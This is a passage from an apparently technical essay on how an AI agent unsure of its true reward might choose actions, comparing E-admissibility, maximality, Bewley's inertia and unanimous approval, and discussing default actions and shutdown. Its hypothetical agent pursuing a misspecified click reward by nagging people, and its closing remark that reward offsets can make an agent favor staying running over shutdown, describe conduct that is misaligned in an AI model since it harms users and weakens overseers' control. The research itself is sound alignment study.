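Suppose x is best under some mixture with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and an available option y dominates x. Then vᵢ(y) > vᵢ(x) for every i. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives y a higher value than x under the mixture. This contradicts the assumption that x is best, so no available option dominates x. The same proof covers the listed candidates, since each is a mixture with all the weight on one candidate.

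Neither rule needs a default, because both always permit at least one option when the list of options is finite. Some option must be best under candidate 1, and that option is E-admissible and therefore maximal.

The proof depends on defining dominance as being strictly better under every candidate. An option worth (10, -5) is worse than A under candidate 2, but it is still E-admissible and maximal because it ties with A under candidate 1. Walley's original definition of maximality has an extra clause that excludes such options. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, note that an option meets Walley's requirement if it is best under a distribution that gives every state a positive probability. For rewards, the corresponding safeguard is to look for an option that is best under a mixture that gives every candidate some weight.

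### Lotteries make the two rules agree

The two rules disagree about C only because the agent has to choose a single option outright. If it could toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, that lottery would be worth 4 under each candidate and would dominate C. Any lottery that picks A with probability between 5/12 and 7/12, and B otherwise, also dominates C.

In general, if the agent has finitely many candidates and options and can use any lottery over the options, an option is maximal exactly when it is E-admissible over all mixtures. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) credit Walley with the original result, which is for sets of probabilities.

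We have already proved that E-admissible options are maximal. For the converse, suppose x is maximal when lotteries are available.

1. Subtract x's list of values from that of every option and lottery, and let S be the set of resulting lists. S is convex, because a lottery between two lotteries is another lottery. It also contains the list of zeros, since x minus itself is zero.
2. Let Q be the set of lists in which every entry is positive. Q is convex too, and it has no member in common with S, since any shared list would belong to something that dominates x.
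3. The separating hyperplane theorem states that a flat boundary can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a constant c such that the weighted sum is at most c for every list in S and at least c for every list in Q.
4. Since S contains the list of zeros, c is at least zero. Since Q contains lists as close to zero as we like, c is at most zero. So c = 0.
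5. No weight can be negative. If wᵢ were negative, a list in Q with a large enough i-th entry would have a negative weighted sum.
6. Divide the weights by their total so that they sum to one. They now define a mixture under which no option or lottery is worth more than x, so x is E-admissible.

The theorem needs all the mixtures because its proof turns weights into a mixture. F remains maximal when lotteries are available, because no lottery over A and B is worth more than 5 under both candidates. But F is best only under mixtures of the two candidates, not under either candidate alone.

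| Option offered alongside A and B | Maximal without lotteries? | Maximal with lotteries? | Best under a listed candidate? | Best under some mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, worth (3, 3) | Yes | No | No | No |
| F, worth (5, 5) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Allowing lotteries never removes an ordinary option from the E-admissible set. A lottery's value under a mixture is an average of the values of its options, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Jansen and colleagues show that a lottery is E-admissible exactly when all the options it might select are joint best under a single distribution. With equal weights, A and B tie for best, so every lottery between them is E-admissible, but no lottery that might select C is.

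The theorem also corrects Levi's account of George and Tony, which gives each man's favourite policy a value of 1 and his least favourite a value of 0. E-admissibility prohibits a phased withdrawal whenever the two men's values for it add up to less than 1. Levi holds that it does so exactly when both values are below 0.5, which is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose George values the phased withdrawal at 0.1 and Tony values it at 0.8. A lottery with a 15% chance of staying the course and an 85% chance of leaving at once is worth 0.15 to George and 0.85 to Tony, so it dominates the phased withdrawal.

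Levi rejects maximality because it permits the phased withdrawal however little both men value it, which he considers an intolerable lowering of standards. A defender of maximality could reply that if George and Tony cannot use a lottery, nobody can name a policy that is better on both views, and that they know one of the extremes must be better but not which one. This defence fails if they can use a lottery, because the lottery is a specific option that both prefer.

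An artificial agent can usually randomise, so the argument that C is permissible because nothing better is available is weak. But the lottery's value of (4, 4) is an average taken before the coin lands. Afterwards the agent will either nag people for clicks or distract them from the survey, and each of these actions has a value of -2 under one of the candidates.

### An exception when the set of mixtures is not closed

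The set of all mixtures of a finite list of candidates is always closed (it includes its boundary), so the theorem applies. It can fail if a designer excludes some of the mixtures in a way that removes part of the boundary, as an example by Schervish and colleagues shows. They state it for probabilities over three states, but we can read it as an example with three candidate rewards and three options:

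- X is worth (0.2, 0.2, 0.2).
- Y is worth (1, 0, 0).
- Z is worth (-1.8, 1.2, 0.2).

Under a mixture with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, X is worth 0.2, Y is worth w₁ and Z is worth 0.2 − 2w₁ + w₂. Suppose the designer admits only mixtures in which w₁ is at most 1/3 and w₂ is at most 2w₁, and requires w₂ to be strictly less than 2w₁ when w₁ is 0.2 or less.

Z is never best under any admitted mixture. If w₁ is 0.2 or less, w₂ is below 2w₁, so Z is worth less than X. If w₁ is above 0.2, Z is worth at most 0.2 and Y is worth more.

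But no lottery over X and Y dominates Z. A lottery that gives Y any chance is worth less than 0.2 when w₁ is below 0.2, while Z's value approaches 0.2 as w₂ approaches 2w₁. A lottery that gives Y no chance is just X, which ties with Z when w₁ is above 0.2 and w₂ equals 2w₁. Z is therefore maximal, even when lotteries are allowed, but not E-admissible.

Adding the mixture with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes Z E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 under it. The addition never changes which options are maximal. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility can distinguish between sets of probabilities that pairwise comparisons cannot. They also prove that the two rules agree again if the set excludes its entire boundary and the available options are lotteries over a finite list. The exception therefore requires a rather unusual set of candidates, and a designer can avoid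 it by including the whole boundary.

### Pairwise comparisons and De Bock's axioms

An agent can tell whether an option is maximal by comparing it with each rival separately, but these comparisons are not enough to establish that it is E-admissible. C is E-admissible when its only rival is A, because it is best under candidate 2, and when its only rival is B, because it is best under candidate 1. It is not E-admissible when A and B are both available, because no single mixture makes it at least as good as both.

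This makes E-admissibility sensitive to the other options available. When the only options are A and C, both are permitted, but adding B rules out C and not A. Levi acknowledges that this violates standard consistency conditions for choice, and he accepts the result. In his view, whether an act is permissible depends strongly on the alternatives.

De Bock shows how the rules differ by starting from choices alone, without assuming any set of probabilities. A choice function takes any finite set of options and returns those the agent does not reject. The agent rejects an option if it is convinced that another option in the set is better by some positive margin, even if it does not know which option or how large the margin is.

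De Bock turns this interpretation into conditions on the choice function. Adding the same gamble to every option must not change which ones the agent rejects. The agent must prefer a guaranteed gain to nothing, and if it prefers each of two gambles to nothing, it must also prefer their sum to nothing. A more technical condition requires a positive margin. E-admissibility and maximality both satisfy all these conditions, which makes them what De Bock calls Archimedean choice functions.

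Two further axioms distinguish them:

- A choice function is binary if it permits an option exactly when it would permit it in a pairwise choice against each rival.
- A choice function is mixing if, whenever a set together with some positive combinations of its gambles must contain one better than nothing, the original set must too. One consequence is that making lotteries over the existing rivals available never leads the agent to reject an option it would otherwise permit.

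De Bock proves that an Archimedean choice function is binary exactly when it is the maximality rule for some set of probabilities, and mixing exactly when it is the E-admissibility rule for some such set. An Archimedean choice function with both properties maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution.

These results carry over to rewards if we treat each candidate reward as a state and its weight as a probability. Maximality lacks the mixing property, since adding the lottery between A and B makes the agent reject C. E-admissibility is not binary, since C passes each pairwise comparison but is rejected when all the options are available. Under De Bock's basic conditions, any rule with both properties must use a single mixture of the candidates, which fixes an exchange rate between them.

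### Testing the rules with linear programs

Testing for maximality over a list of candidates takes only pairwise comparisons. With five options and two candidates, the agent needs at most 40 comparisons of numbers. If linear constraints define the admitted set instead, as with a coin whose chance of heads has a lower and an upper limit, the agent can find the smallest expected value of y minus x over the set. If this minimum is above zero, y dominates x. Finding each minimum is a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

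E-admissibility requires one linear program for each option. Utkin and Augustin give a method for sets of probabilities, and for all mixtures of candidate rewards it becomes:

maximise z = w₁ + … + wₙ

subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, z ≤ 1, and Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) ≥ 0 for every available y.

The option x is E-admissible exactly when the maximum is 1. For C, the comparisons with A and B give the constraints

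−7w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 0 and 5w₁ − 7w₂ ≥ 0.

Adding these gives −2w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0, so both weights must be zero. The maximum is therefore 0, and C fails. For F the constraints are −5w₁ + 7w₂ ≥ 0 and 7w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 0. Equal weights satisfy both, so the maximum is 1.

Another linear program tests whether x is still maximal when lotteries are available. It looks for the lottery that beats x by the largest margin ε under every candidate:

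maximise ε

subject to Σ λ(y)vᵢ(y) ≥ vᵢ(x) + ε for every i,

where λ(y) is the lottery's chance of selecting y, and these chances are non-negative and sum to one. The option is maximal exactly when the largest margin is zero. For C it is 1, which the fair coin between A and B achieves.

Linear programming duality implies that this margin equals x's smallest shortfall from the best option across all mixtures. C's smallest shortfall is also 1, at equal weights, where A and B are worth 4 and C is worth 3. The equality gives a second proof that the two rules agree when lotteries are available. If no lottery beats x under every candidate, x's smallest shortfall is zero, so some mixture makes x best.

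*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to sets of distributions that an agent infers from someone's choices. If a person rejects one of three options, we learn that at least one of the other two is better, but not which one. The admitted set can then be non-convex, so that it contains two distributions but not every average of them. The algorithm picks one possibly better option for each rejection, treats every combination of picks as a separate case, and runs a linear test on each case. An option is E-admissible if it passes in at least one case. The number of cases can grow quickly. Ten rejections, each with three options that might have been better, produce 59,049 cases.

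### How far an option is from being E-admissible

Jansen and colleagues define a range of rules between E-admissibility and maximality. An E-admissible option is at least as good as all its rivals under a single distribution, whereas for a maximal option the distribution can differ from rival to rival. They call an option E_ε-admissible if it is at least as good as each rival under some distribution, and these distributions are all within a distance ε of each other. At ε = 0 this is E-admissibility, and for a large enough ε it is maximality. For any fixed ε, a single linear program can check whether such distributions exist for an option.

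In their example there are two states, and the probability of the first lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Four options pay (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 11/35). All four are maximal, but only the first two are E-admissible. The other two tie for the highest worst-case expected value, so a pessimist has no reason to favour either. If we measure the distance between two distributions by summing the absolute differences in their state probabilities, (0.6, 11/35) passes at ε = 0.2, while (0.4, 0.4) fails even at 0.3. Jansen and colleagues suggest this is a reason to prefer (0.6, 11/35).

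C is at least as good as A if the weight on candidate 1 is at most 5/12, and at least as good as B if that weight is at least 7/12. The closest two mixtures that meet one condition each differ by 1/6 in each of the two weights, so by this measure C passes once ε reaches 1/3.

Jansen and colleagues also measure how securely an option is E-admissible. An option's maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions under which it is best, where distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one state. This can mislead if the set of such distributions is long and thin, so they add a uniform extent, which depends on the largest cube-like region that fits inside the set. In their example, the maximal extents of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform extents are 0.15 and 0.1. By both measures, (1, 0) is optimal for a wider range of distributions, which they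 take as an argument for choosing it.

These measures are less useful for candidate rewards, because they depend on the exchange rate. A is best when the weight on candidate 1 is at least 1/2 and B when it is at most 1/2, so each has a maximal extent of 0.5. If we multiply candidate 1's values by ten, A is best whenever the weight is at least 1/11. Its extent rises to about 0.91 and B's falls to about 0.09, while the ε that C needs falls from 1/3 to about 0.11. The same options remain maximal and E-admissible. Distances between probabilities do not have this problem, because probabilities have a natural scale.

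## Do these rules mean acting only when every candidate approves?

A cautious designer might want an agent to act only when all of its candidate rewards favour the action. Let us say that a candidate approves of an action if it gives the action a strictly higher expected value than the default, and opposes it if it gives the action a lower one. Under the unanimous-approval policy, the agent takes an action x in place of the default d only if

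vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(d) for every i.

An option x dominates the default d exactly when every candidate approves of replacing d with x, so Bewley's inertia rule implements the policy of acting only with unanimous approval. The rule is slightly stricter than the policy. An agent that never acted would comply with the policy, but the rule requires the agent to leave the default whenever some option dominates it, and never to replace it with a dominated option.

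Of the three rules, only inertia excludes every action that any candidate ranks below the default. Maximality requires only that no available option dominates the chosen one, and E-admissibility requires only that at least one candidate, or a mixture of candidates, ranks it first. Both can therefore permit an action that 99 candidates out of 100 rank below the default, as long as the remaining candidate ranks it first. If the default is available, these two rules guarantee only that at least one candidate ranks a permitted option at least as high as the default, since otherwise the default would dominate it.

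Aldred's *Results* (2026), a report on an essay competition about acting under deep uncertainty, quotes a judge who calls being uniquely best under one probability distribution "a very thin form of support". For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution but terrible under another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

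### Comparing the rules in the example

In the table of five options, E-admissibility forbids C, which both candidates approve and inertia selects. It permits A and B, which the unanimous-approval policy rules out because candidate 2 opposes A and candidate 1 opposes B.

Now suppose C and D are unavailable and the agent cannot use lotteries. Both candidates no longer approve of any one action, so an inert agent does nothing (N). E-admissibility excludes N, because under every mixture at least one of A and B is worth at least 4, while N is worth 0. An agent following E-admissibility must therefore do something that one of its candidates opposes. Maximality permits A, B and N.

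*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) describes a similar case in which the doubt is about facts. Someone thinks the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) lies between 45% and 65%. Supporting a pause looks best at 65% and opposing it looks best at 45%, so maximality permits supporting it, opposing it or doing nothing. The unanimous-approval policy, with doing nothing as the default, would permit only doing nothing.

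### When the agent can use lotteries

Both candidates approve of a fair coin flip between A and B, worth (4, 4), so an inert agent that can use lotteries would leave N. It could use any lottery between A and B that gives A a probability strictly between 1/6 and 5/6.

More generally, suppose one action gains g₁ under candidate 1 and loses l₂ under candidate 2, while another loses l₁ under candidate 1 and gains g₂ under candidate 2. A lottery that selects the first action with probability λ, and the second otherwise, dominates doing nothing if

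λg₁ > (1 − λ)l₁ and (1 − λ)g₂ > λl₂.

Some λ satisfies both inequalities exactly when g₁g₂ > l₁l₂. For A and B, g₁g₂ is 100 and l₁l₂ is 4, so the condition holds. Rescaling a candidate multiplies both products by the same number, so the condition doesn't depend on an exchange rate.

If each loss were 12 instead of 2, the products would be 100 and 144, and no lottery between the two actions would have both candidates' approval. Doing nothing would then be best under the mixtures that put a weight between 5/11 and 6/11 on candidate 1. This is the earlier separation result applied to the default. With finitely many options and candidates, and all lotteries allowed, the default is best under some mixture exactly when no option or lottery dominates it.

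An inert agent that can use lotteries therefore keeps the default exactly when the default is E-admissible over all mixtures. E-admissibility alone is more permissive. With losses of 12, it permits doing nothing but also permits both risky actions, because each risky action is best under one candidate.

### Approving a lottery and approving its outcome

One candidate will disapprove of whichever action the coin selects, so an agent that applied the unanimous-approval policy again after the coin landed would refuse to take that action.

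Both candidates would even approve of a lottery that usually selects something they both oppose. Suppose an action G is worth (-0.2, -0.2). A lottery with a 90% chance of G and a 5% chance each of A and B is worth 0.22 under both candidates. An inert agent would not choose this lottery, because the fair coin between A and B dominates it. Still, the example shows that approval of a lottery implies little about approval of its outcome.

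A designer could instead require every candidate to approve of each action that a lottery might select. The agent would then keep N if A and B were the only alternatives. But ordinary actions also have uncertain results. A helpful conversation might upset someone, so requiring approval of every possible result would rule out almost everything. The stricter test is more plausible if it covers only randomness that the agent introduces, since the agent can still decline to act after seeing which action its lottery selects.

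Randomising can make sense when several people have equal claims, because a coin toss gives each of them a fair chance. This argument doesn't carry over easily to candidate rewards, because if the developers meant to reward smiles, an even chance that the agent pursues clicks isn't fair to anyone.

### How the agent chooses among permitted options

As *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* notes, E-admissibility does not produce a preference ordering. An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality needs a second stage to choose among the permitted options, and this stage largely determines how cautious the agent is.

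The simplest second stage is to pick arbitrarily among the permitted options, which offers no protection against A or B. It can also lower the expected payoff. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) considers someone who thinks the first of two possible states has a probability between 30% and 40%. The person expects to face a choice among three options, with every combination of payoffs from zero up to some maximum equally likely, and picks at random whenever a rule permits several. Under every probability in the range, both maximality and E-admissibility have a lower expected payoff than choosing whatever is best at 35%. But always using one compromise mixture isn't especially cautious either, since with equal weights the agent would still choose A or B over C.

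Levi's second stage, a security test, selects the E-admissible option with the best worst case. A and B tie at -2. C guarantees 3, but the agent has already excluded it. If the agent applied the security test first, it would choose C.

The agent could also keep the default whenever its first-stage rule permits this. Under maximality, such an agent keeps N when only A and B are available. If C is added, C dominates N, so the agent no longer keeps N and may choose A, B or C. Adding an action that both candidates approve has therefore made it permissible to take one that candidate 2 opposes. Inertia avoids this because only an action that dominates the default can replace it.

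The table compares these second stages when lotteries are not available. A\* and B\* are worth (10, -12) and (-12, 10).

| Available options | Inertia | Maximality, keeping N if permitted | E-admissibility, keeping N if permitted | E-admissibility, then security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, N | C | A, B or C | A or B | A or B |
| A, B, N | N | N | A or B | A or B |
| A\*, B\*, N | N | N | N | N |

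### Completing Bewley's preferences by caution

Economists have studied the related problem of how to extend an incomplete ranking to a complete one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe a person with two sets of preferences. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective preferences may be incomplete, but the subjective ones are complete because the person has to choose.

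Two conditions connect them:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant option f, which gives the same result in every state, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

The theorem also assumes standard axioms for both sets of preferences. The objective preferences satisfy independence and rank all constant options, while the subjective ones satisfy independence only for mixtures with constant options. Gilboa and colleagues prove that all these assumptions hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions such that:

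- f is objectively at least as good as g when E_π[u(f)] ≥ E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π;
- f is subjectively at least as good as g when the minimum of E_π[u(f)] over Π is at least the minimum of E_π[u(g)].

The objective preferences are Bewley's, except that they use "at least as high" instead of "higher". The subjective ones follow the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst-case expected value. Both use the same set of probabilities.

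The earlier coin, with a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, shows why. A bet paying 4 on heads has an expected value between 1.12 and 2.8. Suppose the person values this bet exactly as much as some sure payment. The payment can't be 1.5, because the bet's expected value is below 1.5 for some chances in the range, so a cautious person would prefer the sure payment. (This step uses a slightly stronger version of Caution, which also breaks ties in favour of certainty.) The payment can't be 1 either, because the bet is objectively at least as good as a sure 1.12, which is better than 1. Only 1.12, the bet's worst-case value, satisfies both conditions.

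The theorem does not transfer directly to candidate rewards. Gilboa and colleagues exclude doubts about tastes by assuming that the person can rank all constant options, but an agent with candidate rewards has such doubts. Whether an option has the same value under every candidate also depends on the candidates' units and zero points.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by setting the default's value to zero under every candidate. An option's minimum value is then positive exactly when every candidate approves of it. Apart from ties at zero, a maximin agent therefore leaves the default in the same cases as an inert agent, and only for an option that every candidate approves of. The only difference is that the maximin agent chooses the approved option with the highest minimum, and which option that is still depends on the exchange rate between the candidates.

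### Following unanimous preferences without being cautious

Caution is optional. Gilboa and colleagues call it "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency and discuss ways to relax it. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* represents incomplete preferences differently. It replaces Caution with its opposite and derives "Reckless" preferences, which rank options by an upper bound on their value instead of a lower one. An agent that judged options by their best case would choose A or B (10) over C (3).

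*Objective and subjective rationality and decisions with the best and worst case* (2020) characterises complete preferences that depend on the most optimistic and most pessimistic expectations. A simple rule of this kind puts weight α on an option's worst value and 1 − α on its best, so A is worth 10 − 12α. The agent prefers A to C if α is below 7/12, and to doing nothing if α is below 5/6.

All of these rules satisfy Consistency, so they never reverse a preference that every candidate shares. But an agent can respect every unanimous preference and still be reckless when its candidates disagree. The unanimous-approval policy is stricter because it also forbids leaving the default when they disagree.

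Developers often train a single reward model on many people's comparisons between an AI system's responses, but this doesn't guarantee that the model respects even unanimous preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, if the model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, it can fail to score one response above another even when every person prefers the first.

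### Giving every component a veto

Steven Byrnes proposes a version of unanimous approval in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* (2020). He imagines a human assistant, Ahmed, who sometimes feels torn about what to do. When he does, Byrnes would want him to do only what he considers clearly good in all respects, or better still to stop and ask. Byrnes suggests building something similar into brain-like AI.

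In Byrnes's model of the brain, a plan combines many small learned models. A plan to put on a sock includes hand movements, knowledge of how socks stretch and the expectation of warmer feet. Each piece has its own reward prediction, and the brain has to combine these into one prediction for the whole plan. Conflict arises when one piece has a very high prediction and another has a very negative one. In the trolley problem, for example, "I will save lives" has a high prediction and "I will directly cause someone's death" has a very negative one.

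A designer could choose how an AI combines these predictions. An average lets good pieces offset bad ones, and a maximum makes a plan attractive if any one piece is. Byrnes favours something closer to the minimum, so that "every little piece of the model gets a veto". He adds that doing nothing should be automatically acceptable when every other option is unappealing.

Giving every piece of a plan a veto is stricter than requiring every candidate reward to approve the plan. A candidate reward evaluates the whole plan, so it can approve of a dental appointment despite the discomfort. If each piece has a veto, the discomfort alone could be enough to reject the appointment. Byrnes acknowledges that the veto needs a threshold, and that a badly chosen one would either stop the AI from doing anything or miss important conflicts.

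A commenter on his proposal was exploring a rule of acting only when no objective's score is negative. The commenter worried that there might always be some remote chance of a bad result, in which case a strict rule would paralyse the agent, and suggested making the agent averse to losses instead.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, develop this idea. They argue that strict maximin could become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. One of their alternatives transforms an action's score x on each objective and then adds the results:

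f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Doing nothing scores zero. Each extra unit of gain adds less to the score than the last, while each extra unit of loss subtracts more. In the table, A scores about 2.4 for its gain of 10 and -6.4 for its loss of 2, a total of -4.0. C scores about 2.8. The agent would choose C, and would do nothing if only A and B were available.

Unlike a strict veto, this method lets a large gain outweigh a small loss. A gain of 10 under one candidate can offset a loss of up to about 1.22 under the other, and a gain of 1,000 raises that limit only to about 2.07. These limits depend on the units, so the method needs a common scale, which the unanimous-approval policy does not.

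Smith and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with one objective for performance and one for safety. In one, an agent delivered bottles that broke if it dropped them. The method learned this task faster than the best previous method, which used a fixed safety threshold. The experiments used only two objectives, so they didn't test whether the method would stay flexible with dozens.

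### Can one marginal candidate block everything?

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the probabilities in Bewley's model as the opinions of a group of experts, each of whom has a veto. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to giving outliers this much power. If an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a minuscule loss to a gain of a million, neither choice is better under maximality. In another of Vinding's cases, maximality permits doing nothing while a group of beings faces lifelong torture, because the expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it.

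Vinding also objects that weak new evidence can have a large effect. If it turns the minuscule loss into a minuscule gain, the verdict jumps from no preference to a strict preference for acting. Much stronger evidence has no effect if it doesn't change the lowest value.

Both objections apply more strongly to inertia. Under maximality, the one unfavourable distribution only prevents the action from dominating doing nothing, so the agent may do either. An inert agent whose default is doing nothing would have to let the torture continue.

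A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) proposes "trimmed maximality" as a remedy. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, ignoring those in a small, symmetric margin at the edge. The contributor argues that people can't say exactly where the edge lies. Someone who describes a probability as between 45% and 65% might equally have said between 42% and 66%. Whether a distribution at the edge belongs in the set is therefore partly arbitrary, so no such distribution should decide the comparison alone.

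The contributor concedes that there is no principled way to decide how much to trim, but argues that trimming nothing is also a choice, and that it gives the least plausible distributions as much power as the most plausible ones.

With candidate rewards, the result also depends on the units each reward is measured in. Suppose the agent ignores mixtures that give either candidate less than 5% of the weight. An option worth (1,000, -0.01) then passes, as Vinding would want. A still fails, because it is worth -1.4 when candidate 1 has a weight of 5%. But if we multiply candidate 1's values by ten, A becomes worth (100, -2), or 3.1 at the same weight, and it passes.

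A designer could avoid mixtures by accepting an option if all but one of the listed candidates approve. This doesn't require common units, but it can produce cycles if the dissenting candidate can differ between comparisons. With ten candidates, ten options can form a circle in which nine candidates prefer each option to the next. Removing one fixed candidate from the list avoids the cycle, but the designer then needs some reason to think this candidate is wrong.

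### Do some candidates deserve less weight?

A commenter on Vinding's essay argues that a set of probability distributions contains no information about which members are more plausible. In the commenter's view, a distribution that is less plausible than another should not be in the set, and those that remain are unranked. Vinding replies that people can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if plausibility had only two levels. He thinks the vague boundary between them suggests that plausibility declines gradually.

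Vinding prefers to measure by degrees how much better one option is than another. In one of his examples, the agent takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. One competition judge objects that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the result. Vinding illustrates this with two options whose values under four distributions are (1, -1, -1, -1) and (0, 0, 0, -2). Their midpoints are 0 and -1, so the first is better to degree 0.5. If something outside the agent's control adds (-1, -1, 1, 1) to both, they become (0, -2, 0, 0) and (-1, -1, 1, -1), and the second is then better to degree 0.5.

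The background does not change the differences between the two options, so it does not affect dominance. Vinding replies that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking, and that an agent might reasonably care about the range of total outcomes. The judge also doubts that people could identify the endpoints of their ranges well enough to use the measure.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) suggests another compromise. It combines the preferences of agents with different reward functions, partly through the proportional veto core, a voting concept under which a group can block a share of the possible policies proportional to its size. One reward function among a hundred would then be able to block only a small share of the policies.

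This makes sense when each reward function belongs to a different person. But for an agent unsure of its reward, the number of similar candidates may reflect only how its designers generated the list. If they produced 99 variants of the click reward and one smile reward, the smile reward would look like an outlier even though it fitted the training data equally well. Under unanimous approval, adding exact copies of a candidate has no effect.

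The smile reward might also be the one the developers intended, in which case ignoring its veto would remove the protection the agent was supposed to provide. If it is wrong, an agent that respects its veto forgoes whatever it could have gained by acting. That loss is small if the default is harmless, but enormous in Vinding's torture case.

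## Choosing the default action

Bewley's rule guarantees that an agent's choice is at least as good as its default under every candidate reward, so if the correct reward is among the candidates, the agent will do at least as well as the default in expectation. This guarantee is worth little when the default is terrible, and the agent will keep even a terrible default until an alternative is better under every candidate. A designer who relies on inertia therefore has to choose the default as carefully as the candidate rewards.

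### What a default must provide

An agent falls back on its default whenever its candidates disagree, so the default must be available in every situation. A single action rarely qualifies. For example, a car can't stay in its lane once the lane ends. The default is therefore better understood as a policy that assigns an available action to each situation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) defines its conservative baseline this way. Similarly, when a new decision problem takes someone by surprise, Bewley lets the person's old plan serve as the default only if it still "applies", meaning that every action it prescribes is still available.

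The default must also have an expected value under every candidate reward function. "Do nothing now" has none until the designer specifies what the agent does afterwards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calculates the value of doing nothing under each of several reward functions by assuming that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues that function as well as it can. This would not work for an inert agent, because the calculation assumes a different course of action for each candidate and the agent will follow only one. The designer has to fix a single continuation, such as doing nothing from now on, and evaluate it under all the candidates.

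The designer also needs a separate argument that the default is safe. Overman and Bayati assume that their baseline causes no harm and acknowledge that specifying a baseline is difficult in some domains.

### The same options with different defaults

The earlier example had five options: A (10, -2), B (-2, 10), C (3, 3), D (1, 1) and N, doing nothing (0, 0). The table shows what an inert agent chooses under different defaults if it cannot use lotteries.

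| Default | Options that both candidates approve | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | C, D | C |
| (4, -3) | A | A |
| (3, 3) | None | Keeps the default |
| (-20, -20) | A, B, C, D, N | A, B or C |

The default worth (4, -3) might be an older program that sends automatic survey reminders, which win some clicks but annoy people. Nagging people until they click, A, is better than this default under both candidates, so the agent does that. It rejects the helpful conversation, C, because under candidate 1 C is worth 3 and the reminders are worth 4. It cannot even turn the reminders off and do nothing, because that would be worth 4 less under candidate 1.

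Any default slightly worse than A under both candidates has the same effect. We can construct such a default for any option that no rival matches or beats under every candidate, so whoever sets the default can steer an inert agent to any of these options.

The default worth (-20, -20) is worse than every other option under both candidate reward functions. The agent may therefore choose any undominated option, as maximality also permits. Inertia adds no caution beyond maximality when the default is terrible under every candidate.

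### Sending no command

Researchers often represent doing nothing as a "no-op", where the agent sends no command for one time step. A no-op is easy to define and usually safe for something like a cleaning robot. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that it can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control. A car on a highway will probably crash if its controller sends no commands. Doing nothing from the start is no safer if the agent took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving.

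A default action that leads to a crash is like the default with rewards (-20, -20). Almost any way of steering is better under every candidate reward function, so requiring an action to beat the default under all of them no longer separates careful driving from reckless driving. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

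Lindner and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. They add that experts could write a safe policy by hand, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

### Continuing the current plan

When something unexpected happens, Bewley's default is to continue the plan already in place. This works better for the car, whose plan is presumably to follow the road. A plan also specifies what happens next, so the agent can evaluate it under each candidate reward function.

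However, the agent may have made its plan before it discovered that its candidate rewards conflict. If clicks and smiles went together in training, it may already be pressing everyone for a click. When it then meets people who smile and leave without answering, its current plan is something like A, and an inert agent keeps A once it is the default.

A plan can also make a later opportunity look worse than it would have looked in advance. In Bewley's example, a person decides how much to borrow against a future income of either 3 or 5, and thinks the chance of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Without insurance, borrowing 2 is undominated. Someone then unexpectedly offers the person insurance. For each unit the person gives up if income is high, the insurance pays two units if income is low. Buying a little is worthwhile if the chance of low income is 1/3 but not if it is 1/6, so the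 person declines.

If the agent had considered the possibility of insurance from the start, borrowing slightly more and planning to insure would have been better under every probability in the range, however unlikely the insurance offer was. Keeping the current plan can therefore preserve a mistake the agent made by failing to consider an option.

### Shutting down

Shutting down is simple, but it can be as dangerous as sending no command if a machine is in the middle of a task. Shifting a candidate reward function's zero point normally leaves dominance between options unchanged. But if shutdown ends the flow of rewards, adding a positive constant to the reward for each step favors options that keep the agent running, which can change which options dominate.

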